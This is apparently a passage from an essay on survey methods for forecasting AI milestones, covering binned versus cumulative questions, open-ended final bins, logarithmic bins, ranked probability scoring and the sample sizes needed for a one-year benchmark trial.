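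An analyst who wants a finite range can assume an arbitrary endpoint for the last bin. The 95% point then falls 7/12 of the way through that bin.

| Assumed end of the last bin | 95% point | Width of the 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2086 | 2078 | 49 years |
| 2106 | 2090 | 61 years |
| 2166 | 2125 | 96 years |

The respondent's answers are the same in every row, so the extra precision in the first row comes from the analyst. If the robot wires its first house in 2085, the miss will look like the respondent's overprecision.

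Existing surveys also have trouble recording forecasts of "never" or of very distant dates. When people in the 2023 survey answered "never" or "infinity" for a date, Grace and colleagues entered 100,000,000 years and fitted the usual gamma curve, which cannot represent "never". They report that the exact number made no difference to their analysis. In the cumulative version of the question on high-level machine intelligence, the last date was 40 years away instead of 50 because of an old mistake that they kept for consistency. Respondents who got this version were not asked about later dates.

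It is more honest to report the respondent's own answers, which were a 5% chance by early 2029 and a 12% chance of "after 2066 or never". Those answers do support a finite 76% range, from the end of 2030 to the end of 2066, with 12% on each side.

A follow-up question could divide the 12% between "later" and "never". If she gives "never" 8%, there is no 95% year. If she gives it 3%, there is one, and another question about dates after 2066 could locate it.

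In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asks separately for the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. The year assumes that the panel does agree before 2100, so 2050 is not the date by which AGI is as likely as not, though readers can easily mistake it for that. If one person gave both answers and meant 2050 as a median, their probability of agreement by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%.

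Partition dependence makes an open-ended last bin even harder to interpret. Suppose a respondent is certain that a robot will do the job before 2067. With six bins and a pull of 0.3 towards equal probabilities, the weighted-average model predicts that she will put 0.3/6 = 5% on "later or never". If she had even a slight doubt, she would put more than 5% there, and her range would have no upper end. The power formula predicts no such effect for a bin she has ruled out completely, so how to read her answer depends on which model is right.

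### Calendar bins and logarithmic bins

The bins in the wiring question get longer further into the future, and most of them end at about twice the wait of the one before, so the scale is roughly logarithmic. The obvious alternative is bins of equal length, such as one per decade.

With ten-year bins, the wiring respondent would put 42% in a single bin, 2027–2036. If we spread that evenly, her 5% point moves from March 2029 to early 2028, because the bin doesn't show that she thinks the next two years are unlikely. Logarithmic bins preserve detail in the near years, when one year makes a large difference to anyone who has to prepare, but they lose it in later years, so someone with a good reason to expect 2050 rather than 2065 cannot show it.

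Both layouts also bias answers, in different directions. Three of the six logarithmic bins in the wiring question end by 2036, so an equal split would give that period 50%. With four decades and a last bin for "later or never", only one of the five bins ends by then, so an equal split would give it 20%. If her belief is 42% and the pull toward an equal split is 0.3, she would state about 44% with the logarithmic bins and 35% with the decades.

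For the length of tasks that AI can complete, the case for a logarithmic scale is stronger, because progress has tended to multiply the length. The RAND review cites measurements in which it doubled about every seven months from 2019. If L is today's length and d is the doubling time in months, the length after t months is

L × 2^(t/d)

Suppose the record is 3.1 hours and a forecaster thinks each doubling could take four to seven months. A year later, the record would be between about 10 and 25 hours. With ten-hour bins, the 0–10 hour bin would cover everything from no progress to 1.7 doublings, while the 40–50 hour bin would cover a third of a doubling. Bins that each cover one doubling (3.1–6.2 hours, 6.2–12.4 hours and so on) match how she thinks about progress. But someone who expects progress to stall would see only one bin for that view and several for rapid growth.

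The analyst should also spread probability within each bin on the scale used to lay out the bins. If equal ratios of waiting time get equal probability, the wiring respondent's median moves from August 2039 back to January 2039. The change is small here, but it grows with the length of the bin.

### A trial on questions that resolve within a year

Organisers could test the formats by asking AI researchers benchmark questions, such as what the best score on a named test will be 12 months from now. They would randomly assign each researcher to fractile, cumulative or partitioned questions and keep her in that format throughout, as AI Impacts does. Half of the partitioned group would get equal bins, and the other half would get bins that divide the range differently, such as one bin per doubling for task lengths. If the two layouts produced very different ranges, the organisers would know that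 the question writer's choice of bins was determining much of the answer.

The cumulative group should get the edges of one of those layouts as its fixed values. Both groups would then give probabilities for the same points, so any difference between their answers would come from having to judge each bin and make the total 100%. The 2010 experiments could not isolate that effect.

Everyone would also give a best guess at the start. After using their format, they would estimate the chance that the result will fall within five points of that guess. Hu and Simmons found that bins could widen people's ranges while making them surer of their guesses, and detecting this requires asking every group the same question.

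Each question should name the version of the test and an agreed organisation whose result counts. The RAND review notes that AI developers often report test results from non-standard prompts, and that outside evaluators often find much lower scores. Questions should also avoid tests on which AI already scores close to 100%, since there is little left to forecast.

For scores with fixed limits, the organisers can compare 90% ranges using the interval score, which penalises both width and misses. Questions about dates need a score that works without an upper end. The ranked probability score takes each bin edge, compares the stated chance by that date with what happened (1 if the event had occurred, 0 if not), and adds up the squared differences. Lower is better. If a robot wires the house in 2040, the invented respondent scores

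0.04² + 0.16² + 0.42² + (1 − 0.72)² + (1 − 0.88)² ≈ 0.30

If no robot ever does, she scores about 1.50, and the organisers don't have to make up an end date for the last bin. The score is proper because the expected squared difference at each date is smallest when she states the probability she believes. The score depends on which dates are chosen, so the organisers must use the same dates for every format. For the fractile group, this means reading the probabilities at those dates from a curve.

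#### How many answers the trial needs

In the election-year quiz, bins raised the hit rate from 54% to 77%. Suppose the organisers want to be able to detect a similar rise, from 55% to 75%. They want an 80% chance of finding it if it is real, and at most a 5% chance of a significant difference in either direction if there is none. The usual formula for the number of independent answers in each group is

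n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With hit rates of 0.55 and 0.75, this is 7.84 × 0.435/0.04, or about 85.3, so each group needs 86. A rise from 65% to 75% would take 326.

When 86 people all answer one question, their hits and misses are not independent, because a single result decides most of them. Giving every group the same questions partly solves this problem, since a surprising result lowers the hit rate in every format. But the benefit of bins will still vary from question to question, because the format matters only when the result is moderately surprising. If the result is close to what everyone expected, nearly every range will contain it, and if it is astonishing, nearly every range will miss it.

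Let τ be the standard deviation of the true difference between two formats from one question to another, s² the variance of a single hit or miss within a question, Q the number of questions and m the number of people per format. If everyone answers every question, the variance of the measured difference is approximately

τ²/Q + 2s²/(mQ)

Adding questions reduces both parts, but adding people reduces only the second. The table uses guesses for τ (30 percentage points) and s² (0.2). An 80% chance of detecting a 20-point rise requires a standard error of at most about 7.1 points.

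| Questions | People per format | Answers per format | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.7 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9.5 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 7.0 points |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 5.1 points |

Ten questions are too few even with 10,000 answers per format, but 20 questions with 1,000 answers per format are just enough. The formula doesn't account for people who give wide ranges to everything, so slightly more than 50 people per format would be safer. It also treats the questions as independent, but AI test scores tend to rise together, so the organisers should choose subjects as different as possible and expect to need more than 20 questions.

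Recruitment looks feasible. Testing three formats, with the partitioned group doubled to cover both layouts, would require about 200 people. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, so at that rate the organisers would have to contact some 1,300. They should pay participants, because AI Impacts found in a pilot that offering $50 substantially raised the response rate.

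A year of benchmark results cannot show how well the formats work over 20 years. But the organisers could add the wiring question to the trial. They could then check immediately how far the ranges in each format overlap, as Carlini did with his readers' forecasts.
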